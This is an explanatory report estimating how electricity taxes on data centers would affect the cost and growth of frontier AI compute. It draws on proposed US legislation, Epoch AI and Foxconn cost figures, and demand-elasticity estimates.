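# Would taxing electricity for data centers slow frontier AI or move it elsewhere?

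## What would an electricity tax on data centers be?

An electricity tax on data centers charges their operators for every kilowatt-hour they use. Virginia began collecting one in July 2026, and members of the US Congress have proposed a national one. Most supporters want the revenue. Some people who worry about the most capable AI systems instead hope that more expensive electricity might slow the training of those systems, which uses a lot of power. The size of this effect would depend on how much of the tax companies absorb, how much more computing they can get from each kilowatt-hour, and how much of their computing they can move to places without the tax.

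### Data centers, training and power

A data center is a building full of servers, with equipment to power and cool them. The servers store and process data, usually for people elsewhere, and handle bank records, video, web searches and, increasingly, AI models. About half the electricity runs the computing equipment and another 40 percent typically runs the cooling, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a guide for the US Congress (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). The guide cites a government study that estimated US data centers used 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the national total, and projected that they would use 521 to 843 billion in 2030. Most data centers buy this power from the local utility. Some contract with a particular power plant that feeds the grid, and some generate their own on site, usually with gas. The source of the power affects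 whether a tax can reach it.

Training frontier models, the most capable of their day, uses a lot of power because it requires so much arithmetic. A recent frontier model takes about 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, which Ostrovsky (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI. To finish in a reasonable time, companies run hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. With a tenth of the chips, training would use roughly the same energy but take ten times as long, and competitors would be ahead by then. The final run used less than a quarter of the research computing budget at the three developers for which Ostrovsky shows figures, and experiments and abandoned models used the rest. Chips become about 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but the power needed to train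 a frontier model has still doubled annually. In an earlier forecast, Epoch AI expected the largest single training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

An electricity tax is charged per kilowatt-hour, a unit of energy, while a gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so a 1-gigawatt data center running at full load uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, so the data center uses as much as about 830,000 homes. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, its operator would owe $87.6 million a year, or $78.8 million at a more realistic 90 percent load, as the trade site Techstrong IT calculates. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, so at that rate one dollar of tax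 would cover more than 160,000 messages.

### Taxes, grid fees, exemptions and revenue

Public debate often fails to distinguish four ways of making data centers pay more. One is a tax per kilowatt-hour, which goes to the treasury and can be spent on anything the legislature chooses. Virginia's tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind. An operator can lower its tax bill only by using less electricity where the tax applies.

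A higher grid fee goes to the utility, and regulators set it to cover what the customer costs the system. In Oregon, for example, data center customers of the utility Portland General Electric have paid 29 percent more on average since July 8, 2026, while households pay 1.3 percent less, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*. A watchdog group put the old price at about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Samayoa (2026), *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity*. If that is right, the increase is roughly 2.3 cents, more than twice the national tax now before Congress. A data center can avoid much of a grid fee by generating its own power, but it would still owe a tax that covers on-site generation.

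Governments can also take away an exemption. Many US states exempt data centers from sales tax on servers. Illinois had granted 27 such exemptions by the end of 2024, worth about $983 million to the recipients, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Data Center Bill Shows Skepticism of Development Costs* (2026). Washington State ended its exemption for replacement servers in July 2026. At the federal level, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed denying most AI data centers "bonus depreciation", the right to deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year of purchase. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, estimates that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, largely by making companies pay sooner. Ending these tax breaks makes chips and buildings more expensive but doesn't change the price of running them.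 Virginia instead kept its exemption for equipment and taxed the electricity.

A tax on data center revenue, such as the one Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon has floated, takes a percentage of the operator's sales, before costs. Lautz and colleagues, who oppose the idea, note that a 4 percent tax on receipts can amount to 40 percent of net income, as it would if the operator keeps ten cents of each dollar it takes in. The tax gives operators no new reason to save power, because two operators with equal sales owe the same amount even if one uses twice the electricity.

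### Who proposes a tax per kilowatt-hour, and why

Representative Andrea Salinas, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026) in August 2026. The bill would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at any facility that mainly houses equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information and has a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt. The charge would apply whether or not the facility is used for AI, so a bank's 2-megawatt server hall would pay the same rate as a 2-gigawatt (2,000-megawatt) AI training site.

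According to the Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas' *Rep. Salinas Introduces Bill to Tax Data Centers* (2026), the tax would apply to both grid power and power generated on site. The office expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, split equally among conservation, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup, highways and loan guarantees for energy projects. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies consumption of 176 billion kilowatt-hours, the figure that the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives for 2023, so the revenue estimate is already out of date. At the consumption projected for 2030, the same rate would raise $5 billion to $8 billion a year. Salinas's stated aim is that "our communities aren't left footing the bill" for the growth of data centers.

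Three months earlier, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had called for an excise tax (a tax on one particular good or activity) on the energy that data centers use. In the op-ed, which her office reprinted as *Warren for TIME* (Warren, 2026), she gives no rate or size threshold and says only that bigger data centers should pay more. She would also raise taxes on corporations, capital gains and wealth, and spend the money on health care, education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance. She promises that America would "stay competitive in the AI race", so a tax that noticeably slowed American frontier training would fail by her own standard.

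In *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff Hebous and Vernon-Lin (2024) calculated a much higher rate for a corrective tax, which is set equal to the harm that a buyer causes and does not pay for. The rate for data centers was 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5.2 cents with the damage that air pollution does to local health. They estimated that the tax could raise as much as $18 billion a year. Both rates cover data centers in general, not just those used for AI. The corresponding rates for cryptocurrency miners are higher, at 4.7 and 8.9 cents, because data centers tend to be where the electricity is cleaner. Even the lower data center rate would add 40 percent to the 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that Oregon's data centers used to pay.

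The harm in this calculation is pollution. Hebous and Vernon-Lin say that limiting warming to 2 degrees would take a carbon price of $85 per ton by 2030. At that price, 3.2 cents corresponds to about 0.38 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. By the same reasoning, a data center on carbon-free power should pay nothing for its emissions, however dangerous the model it trains. Hebous and Vernon-Lin suggest credits for operators that contract for zero-emission power. They would prefer a broad carbon price coordinated across countries, and warn that strict rules in one place could push the industry to places with laxer ones.

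Other proposals focus mainly on household bills. In California, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Protect Ratepayers from High Costs of Data Centers*, from the Office of State Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes an energy surcharge whose proceeds would offset rate increases for residents. The advocacy group Public Citizen wants a federal excise tax on data centers' energy use, with a tax rate that could change if the operator helps lower residential electricity rates. Public Citizen's *Response to Senator Ron Wyden's Data Center Tax Proposal* (2026) comes closest of all these proposals to addressing AI safety, because it lists AI safety programs among the possible uses for the revenue.

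The people who have drafted or costed these taxes want revenue, lower household bills or cleaner air. Slowing AI is a different goal, and it is hard to combine with raising revenue. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, and that one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. A legislator counting on $1.76 billion a year for housing and highways has good reason to choose a rate that data centers will keep paying.

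### Measuring the response

Economists use price elasticity to measure how much less people buy when the price rises. It is the percentage fall in the quantity bought for each 1 percent rise in price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the price of computing cuts purchases by 5 percent. Tax incidence is how the burden of a tax is divided, regardless of who formally pays it. If a data center operator pays $100 million in tax and recovers $70 million by raising prices, its customers bear 70 percent of the tax.

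A company relocates data center capacity when the tax leads it to build or run that capacity in another jurisdiction instead of the taxed one. The leakage rate is the increase in capacity elsewhere divided by the reduction in the taxed jurisdiction. If the tax leaves a state with 500 megawatts less than it would otherwise have had, and other places with 300 megawatts more, leakage is 60 percent and the world has 200 megawatts less.

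How much this leakage matters depends on the purpose of the tax. A state that wants to relieve its own grid has cut demand by 500 megawatts and may not care whether some of it moved elsewhere. For someone worried about what a frontier model could do anywhere, only the net reduction of 200 megawatts counts, and at a leakage rate of 100 percent there would be no net reduction.

### What a taxed company can do

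The operator of a 1-gigawatt site that owes $87.6 million a year in electricity tax can pay it out of profits or by raising prices. Ostrovsky thinks companies willing to buy the chips will probably be able to pay for the power, since energy costs little compared with hardware. In that case, the government collects the tax and the computing continues as before.

The operator can use less electricity by improving its cooling, installing newer chips or adopting training methods that need less arithmetic. Cutting its use by a tenth would save it about $8.8 million in tax and, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, $70 million on the power itself, so most of the incentive to economize existed before the tax. Lower consumption also doesn't necessarily mean less computing, because the operator can spend the savings on running more chips.

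An existing data center stays where it is, but the company can build its next one in another state or country, or shift work to servers it already has there. Installing gas turbines at the same site would let the company avoid a tax on the electricity utilities sell, but not the Salinas bill, which counts all the electricity a site uses, whatever the source.

The company can also build less. This is the only one of the four responses that directly lowers the world's total compute, meaning the computing power available to train and run AI models. Even then, the company may not cut frontier training, because the tax is the same whether a kilowatt-hour is used to answer a customer's question or to train the next model, and the company chooses which use to reduce.

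## How much of the cost of frontier AI is electricity?

Electricity makes up about 7 percent of the yearly cost of a typical large AI data center in the United States. Most of the rest goes to chips and the equipment around them. A tax that raised the price of power by 10 percent would raise the cost of running such a site by about 0.7 percent, if the operator did nothing to reduce it. Other estimates, for different sites and for the development of particular models, range from 2 percent to 14 percent. They differ largely because the analysts assumed different power prices and some counted salaries.

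### A 1-gigawatt data center

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated the yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt AI data center owned by a US hyperscaler (a very large technology company, such as Microsoft or Google, that runs its own data centers). Epoch modeled a simplified site that is filled with Nvidia GB200 servers and buys all its power from the grid. The gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, so the whole site can draw more.

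Three inputs determine the electricity bill. For each kilowatt-hour that the computing equipment uses, cooling and power losses take another 0.14, which gives an overhead factor of 1.14. The equipment runs at 71 percent of its capacity on average. The price is 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of what industrial customers paid in each state in 2024, with more weight on the states that have more data center projects. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the site therefore uses

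1,000,000 × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 ≈ 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year,

which costs about $590 million. Epoch AI puts the total yearly cost at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the whole site, and electricity is 7 percent of that.

The total also includes maintenance, wages, land, water and property taxes, but servers and buildings dominate it. A company pays for those mostly up front, so to compare them with a yearly power bill Epoch AI has to spread the price over the years of use. The method is the one a bank uses to work out a mortgage payment. It finds the equal yearly sum that would repay the purchase, with interest, by the end of the equipment's useful life. For a life of n years and a yearly rate r, that sum is

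r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

for each dollar spent. The rate is what the company pays, on average, to raise money from lenders and shareholders. Epoch AI arrives at 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the building, which lasts longer. A billion dollars of servers therefore costs $240 million a year. A five-year life at 6.5 percent would produce a factor of 0.24, and so would a six-year life at 11.5 percent.

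Electricity's share of the cost depends more on how long the chips are assumed to last than on anything in the power bill. Epoch AI calculates that the site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The electricity bill is the same in both cases, so it makes up 4.5 percent of the cost in the first and 8.4 percent in the second. Chips rarely wear out in three years, but a company at the frontier may want to replace them by then because newer ones do more work for the same money. An electricity tax would raise that company's costs by a smaller percentage than those of a company that keeps its servers for seven years.

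### What a tax would add

The table applies four tax rates to Epoch AI's site. Virginia already charges the lowest, and 3.2 cents is the rate that IMF staff calculated for climate damage. No legislature has proposed a rate close to 10 or 50 cents, but those rates show how high a tax would have to be to change the cost of computing much.

| Tax per kilowatt-hour | Rise in the price of power | Yearly tax bill | Rise in total yearly cost |
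|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 cents | 13% | $78 million | 0.9% |
| 3.2 cents | 38% | $227 million | 2.7% |
| 10 cents | 120% | $709 million | 8% |
| 50 cents | 600% | $3.5 billion | 42% |

These figures assume that the site keeps using the same amount of electricity. If the operator uses less, it pays less than the table shows. The figures also depend on the life of the chips. With a three-year life, the 50-cent tax adds 27 percent to the total, and with a seven-year life it adds 51 percent. Virginia's tax adds 0.6 to 1.1 percent over the same range.

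Raising the total cost by a tenth would take a tax of 12 cents, which is more than the power itself costs. Doubling the total cost would take a tax of $1.20.

Changes in hardware costs can easily outweigh a tax of a few cents per kilowatt-hour. An earlier version of the same cost model, for a smaller site with an older generation of Nvidia servers, gave $10.8 million per megawatt instead of $8.5 million. The $2.3 million difference is equivalent to a tax of about 32 cents per kilowatt-hour. Part of it comes from better data and part from the change of servers, so it doesn't cleanly measure how fast costs fall. But it suggests that a company planning a new site will worry far more about what it pays Nvidia than about a 1-cent tax.

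Busier servers would raise the electricity bill somewhat. At 90 percent utilization instead of 71, the site would use 9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, electricity would be almost 9 percent of the total cost, and Virginia's rate would add 1.1 percent.

### Foxconn's higher estimate

Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of the world's AI servers, has given a share about twice as high. Its chairman, Young Liu, said publicly on June 18, 2026 that power for AI data centers is expensive and that the hardware's depreciation, its yearly loss of value, is more expensive still, according to the Taiwanese Central News Agency's *劉揚偉：AIDC資本支出高用電量大 4類群體帶動需求* (2026).

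*Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba), which relies on Taiwanese press coverage, gives cost figures for a 1-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Building it would cost $47 billion, with about $32 billion going to 3,557 racks of servers at $9.1 million each and roughly $15 billion to everything else. Each year, electricity would cost $1.3 billion and depreciation $7.8 billion. If those were the only costs, electricity would make up 14 percent.

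The figures may not come from Foxconn's own accounts. According to *鸿海董事长：每1GW Vera Rubin数据中心，资本开支高达470亿美元，每年电力成本13亿美元*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Liu was citing data when he gave the figures, but the article does not name the source of the data. The press accounts also don't give the price of power or the load behind the $1.3 billion. A site that drew a full gigawatt all year would have to pay 14.8 cents per kilowatt-hour to reach that total. With the consumption in Epoch AI's model, the price would be more than 18 cents.

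The whole difference between the two estimates comes from the power bill. Replacing Foxconn's $1.3 billion with Epoch AI's $590 million, while keeping Foxconn's depreciation, lowers electricity's share from 14 percent to 7. Foxconn's comparison also leaves out interest, wages and maintenance. Converting the $47 billion to an annual cost with Epoch AI's factors, which include interest, would lower the share to about 12 percent even with Foxconn's high power bill.

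A tax would raise costs by nearly the same percentage under both estimates, even though electricity's share of the total is twice as large in one as in the other. This is because a government charges the tax per kilowatt-hour, whatever the operator paid for the power. Virginia's rate on a full gigawatt all year comes to $96 million, or 1.1 percent of Foxconn's $9.1 billion. In Epoch AI's model, the same rate adds 0.9 percent.

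### The training of Grok 4

The best-documented recent example of training a single model is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million.

The energy estimate starts from 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies that power by 2.03 to include the other hardware in the cluster, by 1.2 for cooling and power losses, and by 0.75 because chips in training usually draw about three quarters of their peak. The result is 1.26 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour.

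Epoch AI estimated the cost of the run in two ways. One multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour, which already includes power. The other adds the cost of the electricity to the value the chips lost during the run. Both gave a median of $490 million. This agreement supports the method but doesn't confirm the chip-hours, which both calculations use and which Epoch AI inferred largely from vague public statements by xAI. An error in the chip-hours would change the energy and the cost in the same proportion, so the estimate of electricity's share of the cost is more reliable than either total.

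Epoch AI assumed that xAI paid between 8 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, electricity made up $25 million to $62 million of the total cost of Grok 4, or 5 to 13 percent, with a middle value of about 8 percent. Virginia's tax would have added $3.4 million, or 0.7 percent, to the total. A tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would have added $31 million (6 percent), and a tax of 50 cents would have added $155 million (32 percent). These percentages are all a little lower than for the 1-gigawatt site because each dollar spent on Grok 4 bought fewer kilowatt-hours.

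A tax on electricity that utilities sell might have raised much less than this, because xAI's data center in Memphis seems to have run mainly on mobile gas turbines during the training.

A company that already owns its chips has paid for them whether it runs them or not, so it will keep them running as long as an hour of computing is worth more than the power and other running costs. An H100 uses about 10.5 cents of electricity an hour at the price in the 1-gigawatt model. A tax of 50 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise that to 74 cents, still well below the $2 an hour the owner could get by renting the chip out. The tax would be a reason to switch the chip off only after its rental price had fallen a long way, as it does when chips grow old.

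### Earlier models

Electricity was already a small share of the cost of earlier models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) broke down the cost of developing four of them: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Energy made up 2 to 6 percent, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent, and pay for research staff, including equity, 29 to 49 percent.

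These percentages are lower than those for Grok 4 mainly because they include salaries in the total cost. When Cottier and colleagues counted only hardware and energy for the final training runs of a larger group of frontier models, energy averaged 9 percent of the cost. Its share of all computing costs would be slightly lower, because that figure leaves out the cost of the building that houses the servers.

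Cottier and colleagues also calculated hardware costs differently from the 1-gigawatt model. They assumed that a chip loses 28 percent of its value each year as better ones come out, and they counted the value lost during a training run as part of its cost. By this measure, GPT-4 cost $40 million. But buying the hardware that trained it cost about $800 million, so OpenAI or its supplier needed 20 times as much money before training could begin. An electricity tax would not raise that upfront cost, which is the harder obstacle for a smaller company.

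Power can be hard to get even when it is cheap. Cottier and colleagues warned that delays in getting power could hold back AI, even though energy was a small part of the cost. Ostrovsky reports that waits for grid connections have since led companies to generate power on site. xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

Companies hurry to get power because idle servers are expensive. In Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt model, everything except electricity costs about $7.9 billion a year, or $22 million a day. If the servers are in place but have no power, the company bears most of that cost and gets no computing. Four days of delay would cost more than a year of Virginia's tax. A company that could start a month sooner by paying an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for a year would save money overall, so a tax of a cent or two is unlikely to change its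 plans. A government would impose a much larger cost by delaying grid connections than by taxing the power.

### Experiments, final runs and inference

The $490 million for Grok 4 leaves out experiments and abandoned models, which took more than three quarters of the research computing budget at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, but the newer figures imply a multiple above 4.

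If xAI followed the same pattern, its research program around Grok 4 used more than 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours, and Virginia's tax on all of it would have been at least $13.6 million. The tax would still have raised computing costs by about 0.7 percent, because including the experiments increases the total computing cost as well as the tax.

The final training run probably accounts for a somewhat larger share of a developer's electricity use than of its spending. Epoch AI points out that chips do less arithmetic per dollar during experiments than in the final run, because they sit idle between experiments and while engineers fix errors. Idle chips also draw less power.

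After a company finishes a model, it uses more electricity to answer requests, which is called inference. The split between research and inference is uncertain and changes from year to year. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports. Epoch AI also cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, or 42 percent of its total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Training's share of computing was higher than 42 percent, because the other expenses include salaries as well as inference.

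Inference has probably become more important since then. ChatGPT had about 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, up from 50 million in 2023, and Ostrovsky estimates that revenue at the fastest-growing frontier company grows roughly tenfold a year. But companies spend much of their new revenue on more research.

Suppose a developer uses half its electricity for inference and half for research, and a fifth of the research power goes into final runs. If it paid $100 million in electricity tax, $50 million would fall on inference, $40 million on experiments and $10 million on final runs. Experiments and final runs both count as frontier training, so half of the tax would fall on the activity that safety advocates want to slow.

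An electricity tax could cost a single developer hundreds of millions of dollars and still be small next to its planned spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, some $33 billion more than its 2025 budget. If all of that computing had the same costs as the 1-gigawatt site and were taxed at Virginia's rate, the tax would add about $460 million. The real tax would be lower, because OpenAI rents much of its computing, and part of the rent is its suppliers' profit.

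Most of the revenue from a general tax on data centers would come from computing by companies other than the frontier AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference together. The frontier developers combined did not use most of it. Even if OpenAI had used all its computing for research, with less than a quarter going to final training runs, those runs would have been under 4 percent of the world total. Their share of the tax would be smaller still, because data centers that do no AI work would also pay it.

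## How far would a tax reduce the computing that companies buy?

If Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour applied everywhere, it would probably reduce the computing that companies buy by less than 2 percent, or about ten days of growth if compute doubles every year. A tax of 10 cents might reduce it by 15 percent, or twelve weeks of growth. These estimates assume that companies respond strongly to cost and can buy as many chips and as much power as they are willing to pay for. Chips and grid connections were scarce in 2026, so the actual effect would probably be smaller.

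### From a tax to a delay

Three numbers determine the response:

fall in compute ≈ electricity's cost share × percentage rise in the price of power × price elasticity of demand for compute

The percentage rise in the cost of computing is electricity's share of that cost multiplied by the percentage rise in the price of electricity. At Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site, electricity makes up 7 percent of the yearly cost and Virginia's tax raises its price by 13 percent, so computing costs 0.9 percent more. If the elasticity of demand is 2, the company buys 1.8 percent less computing.

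A company with a fixed computing budget has an elasticity of 1, because the same money buys 0.9 percent less when computing costs 0.9 percent more. An elasticity of 2 means the company also cuts its budget by about 0.9 percent. With an elasticity below 1, it spends more to keep most of the computing it had planned.

For large taxes, multiplying the percentage rise in cost by the elasticity overstates the fall in computing purchased. If total cost rises by a fraction c and the elasticity is η, the company buys (1 + c)^−η times as much as before. A 10-cent tax raises the cost of the site by 8.3 percent, so an elasticity of 2 implies a fall of 15 percent, compared with 17 percent from multiplication.

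Because companies buy more compute every year, a fall of this kind amounts to a delay. Suppose the tax reduces compute by a fraction f and compute grows at a continuous rate g. The company then reaches any given level of compute later than it would have without the tax, by

T = −ln(1 − f) / g

With one doubling a year, the growth rate g is ln 2, or 0.693. Dividing a fall of 1.8 percent by that rate gives a delay of 0.026 years, or about ten days. The table gives the fall and the delay for other taxes and elasticities at the same growth rate.

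| Tax per kilowatt-hour | Rise in total cost | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 1.1 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 cents | 0.9% | 0.5%, 2 days | 1.0%, 5 days | 1.8%, 10 days |
| 10 cents | 8.3% | 4%, 3 weeks | 8%, 7 weeks | 15%, 12 weeks |
| 50 cents | 42% | 16%, 3 months | 32%, 7 months | 50%, 1 year |

The power needed for frontier training was doubling every year as of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but compute has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reports that AI compute capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year as of November 2026. At that rate, the ten-day delay shrinks to seven days and the twelve-week delay to less than nine weeks. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, Virginia's tax would cause a delay of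 less than six days.

### Level and growth

A constant tax reduces a company's compute by the same percentage every year. Suppose that without a tax it would have 100, 200 and 400 units of compute in three successive years. With Virginia's rate and an elasticity of 2, it would have 98.2, 196.4 and 392.8. Its compute would still double each year, so even ten years after the tax began, it would reach each level about ten days later than it would have without the tax.

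To slow the growth of compute, a government would have to keep raising the tax. With an elasticity of 2, making compute grow 1.87-fold a year instead of doubling, which is a tenth slower, would require a tax of about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in the first year. The government would then have to keep raising it, to 50 cents after ten years. By then, compute would be one year behind where it would have been without the tax.

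A constant tax could have a growing effect if servers became cheaper relative to the power they draw, because it would then add a larger percentage to the total cost. It could also slow growth by taking cash that companies would otherwise invest. Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A company in that position has to borrow to replace what it pays in tax. At Virginia's rate, though, the extra borrowing would be less than 1 percent of the site's yearly cost.

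### The demand for an input

Electricity is an input to computing, and computing is an input to AI models. Economists have a standard formula for how the demand for an input responds to its price, which they owe to Alfred Marshall and John Hicks:

E = s × η + (1 − s) × σ

Here E is the price elasticity of demand for the input, s is the input's share of total cost, and η is the price elasticity of demand for the finished product. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the company can make the same amount of product with less of this input and more of others. The term s × η is the scale effect. When the input's price rises 1 percent, the product becomes s percent more expensive, so customers buy less of it and the company needs less of every input. The formula holds for competitive companies that can double their output by doubling every input and can buy as much of the other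 inputs as they want at the going price.

For electricity at the 1-gigawatt site, s is 0.07. If η is 2, the scale effect is 0.14. If better cooling and more efficient chips make σ equal to 0.2, that adds 0.19. The elasticity of demand for electricity is then 0.33, and Virginia's tax reduces the site's power use by about 4 percent. But compute falls by only 1.8 percent, because the rest of the saving comes from using less power for the same computing. Judging the tax by data centers' power use would therefore overestimate how much it had slowed AI.

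The same formula applies to a developer that combines compute with the work of researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for this case in two ways. When they counted compute itself, σ was 2.58, so developers could easily substitute compute for researchers or researchers for compute. When they instead counted experiments near the scale of frontier models, σ was −0.10, which is effectively zero and means that developers can hardly replace experiments with researchers.

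The disagreement is over which price to use. Developers spent a falling share of their budgets on wages while compute was getting cheaper relative to researchers, which suggests that they were replacing researchers with compute. But frontier experiments need more compute as models grow, and the price of one experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, developers kept paying for experiments because they couldn't do without them.

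If compute is 60 percent of a developer's research budget and the elasticity of demand for its product is 1.1, Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate implies an elasticity of demand for compute of about 1.7, and their lower estimate implies about 0.7, both below the assumed 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls their findings inconclusive and suggests that developers could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

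### How weak the estimates are

The product elasticity of 1.1 comes from the market for tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge for when people use their models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often host the same open model at different prices. They compared each host's daily use as prices changed and found that a 10 percent higher price was associated with about 11 percent fewer tokens.

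This overstates how much the whole market would respond. A customer who leaves one host for a cheaper one still uses tokens, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues say the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller in the short run, though it could be larger over several years, since companies take time to decide how much to use AI. Their estimate also leaves out people who use chatbots directly. Because developers charge more for tokens than the computing costs them, a 0.9 percent rise in the cost of computing would raise token prices by less than 0.9 percent, even if developers passed on every dollar.

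Other estimates from OpenRouter are much lower. In *State of AI* (2026), a model that costs 10 percent less is used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. But better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, which hides some of the effect of price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates an elasticity of about 0.1 for tokens per request, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that higher prices reduce use at all.

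Long-run trends seem to point to a stronger response. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality of AI output falls by about 70 percent a year. OpenRouter's traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Dividing the growth rate of traffic by the rate of price decline gives an apparent elasticity of about 3, but some of that growth came from better models, new applications and OpenRouter's own popularity rather than lower prices. An elasticity of 2 is therefore possible over several years, but the evidence for it is thin.

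*Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026) combines 4,720 estimates from 462 studies and finds a short-run elasticity of about 0.16, or 0.09 in the studies that best isolate the effect of price. The scale effect of 0.14 at the 1-gigawatt site falls between these two figures. However, the studies cover electricity users in general, few of whom closely resemble an AI data center, so they offer little guidance here.

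Some models of the power market simply assume how data centers respond to prices. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, built a simplified model of the Texas market, in which wholesale power starts at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. They assumed that data centers would stop buying power entirely at 15 cents and other customers at 7. Under that assumption, adding Virginia's tax to the starting price would cut data centers' demand by 17 percent, about ten times the fall in compute in the calculation above. But a rise from 3 cents to 15 would add only a tenth to the cost of Epoch AI's site, which is hardly enough to make every data center in Texas stop buying power. Their demand curve makes data centers less sensitive to price than other customers, as they intended, but they didn't estimate it from data centers' behavior. A working paper by Darmouni, Lehner and Zhang, which HEC Paris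 summarizes, instead holds data centers' demand fixed.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that US states with lower power prices gained more data center capacity. This correlation may help explain where companies build, but it can't show how much less they would build in total if power cost more everywhere.

### When chips are scarce

The calculations so far assume that chipmakers will sell any number of chips at the going price. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described chip production as a binding constraint on AI computing, because new factories take years to build. Demand still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

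If chipmakers can't make more chips, and every chip they make finds a buyer, a modest tax doesn't change how much compute the world has. It changes who profits from it. Between a fixed supply and an unlimited one, the response is

fall in compute ≈ rise in cost × η × e / (η + e)

where e is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers increase production when they receive 1 percent more. Buyers bear a fraction e / (η + e) of the tax, and sellers bear the rest. If e is very large, buyers bear all of it and the earlier formula returns. If e is zero, compute doesn't fall. With an η of 2 and an e of 0.5, sellers bear 80 percent of Virginia's tax and compute falls by less than 0.4 percent, or two days of growth.

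Chipmakers could absorb the tax by cutting their prices. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) gives the example of a chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75 percent, which leaves $30,000 after production costs. Suppose the chip and the equipment around it draw 1.26 kilowatts, as Nvidia's H100 did in the training of Grok 4. If the chip ran all year, its owner would owe $121 under Virginia's tax. Taking a server's yearly cost as 0.24 times its price, Nvidia could offset that tax by cutting the chip's price by about $500. Offsetting a tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would take a cut of $4,600, and a 50-cent tax would take $23,000, which would still leave Nvidia $7,000. The cuts would be larger for newer chips, which draw more power.

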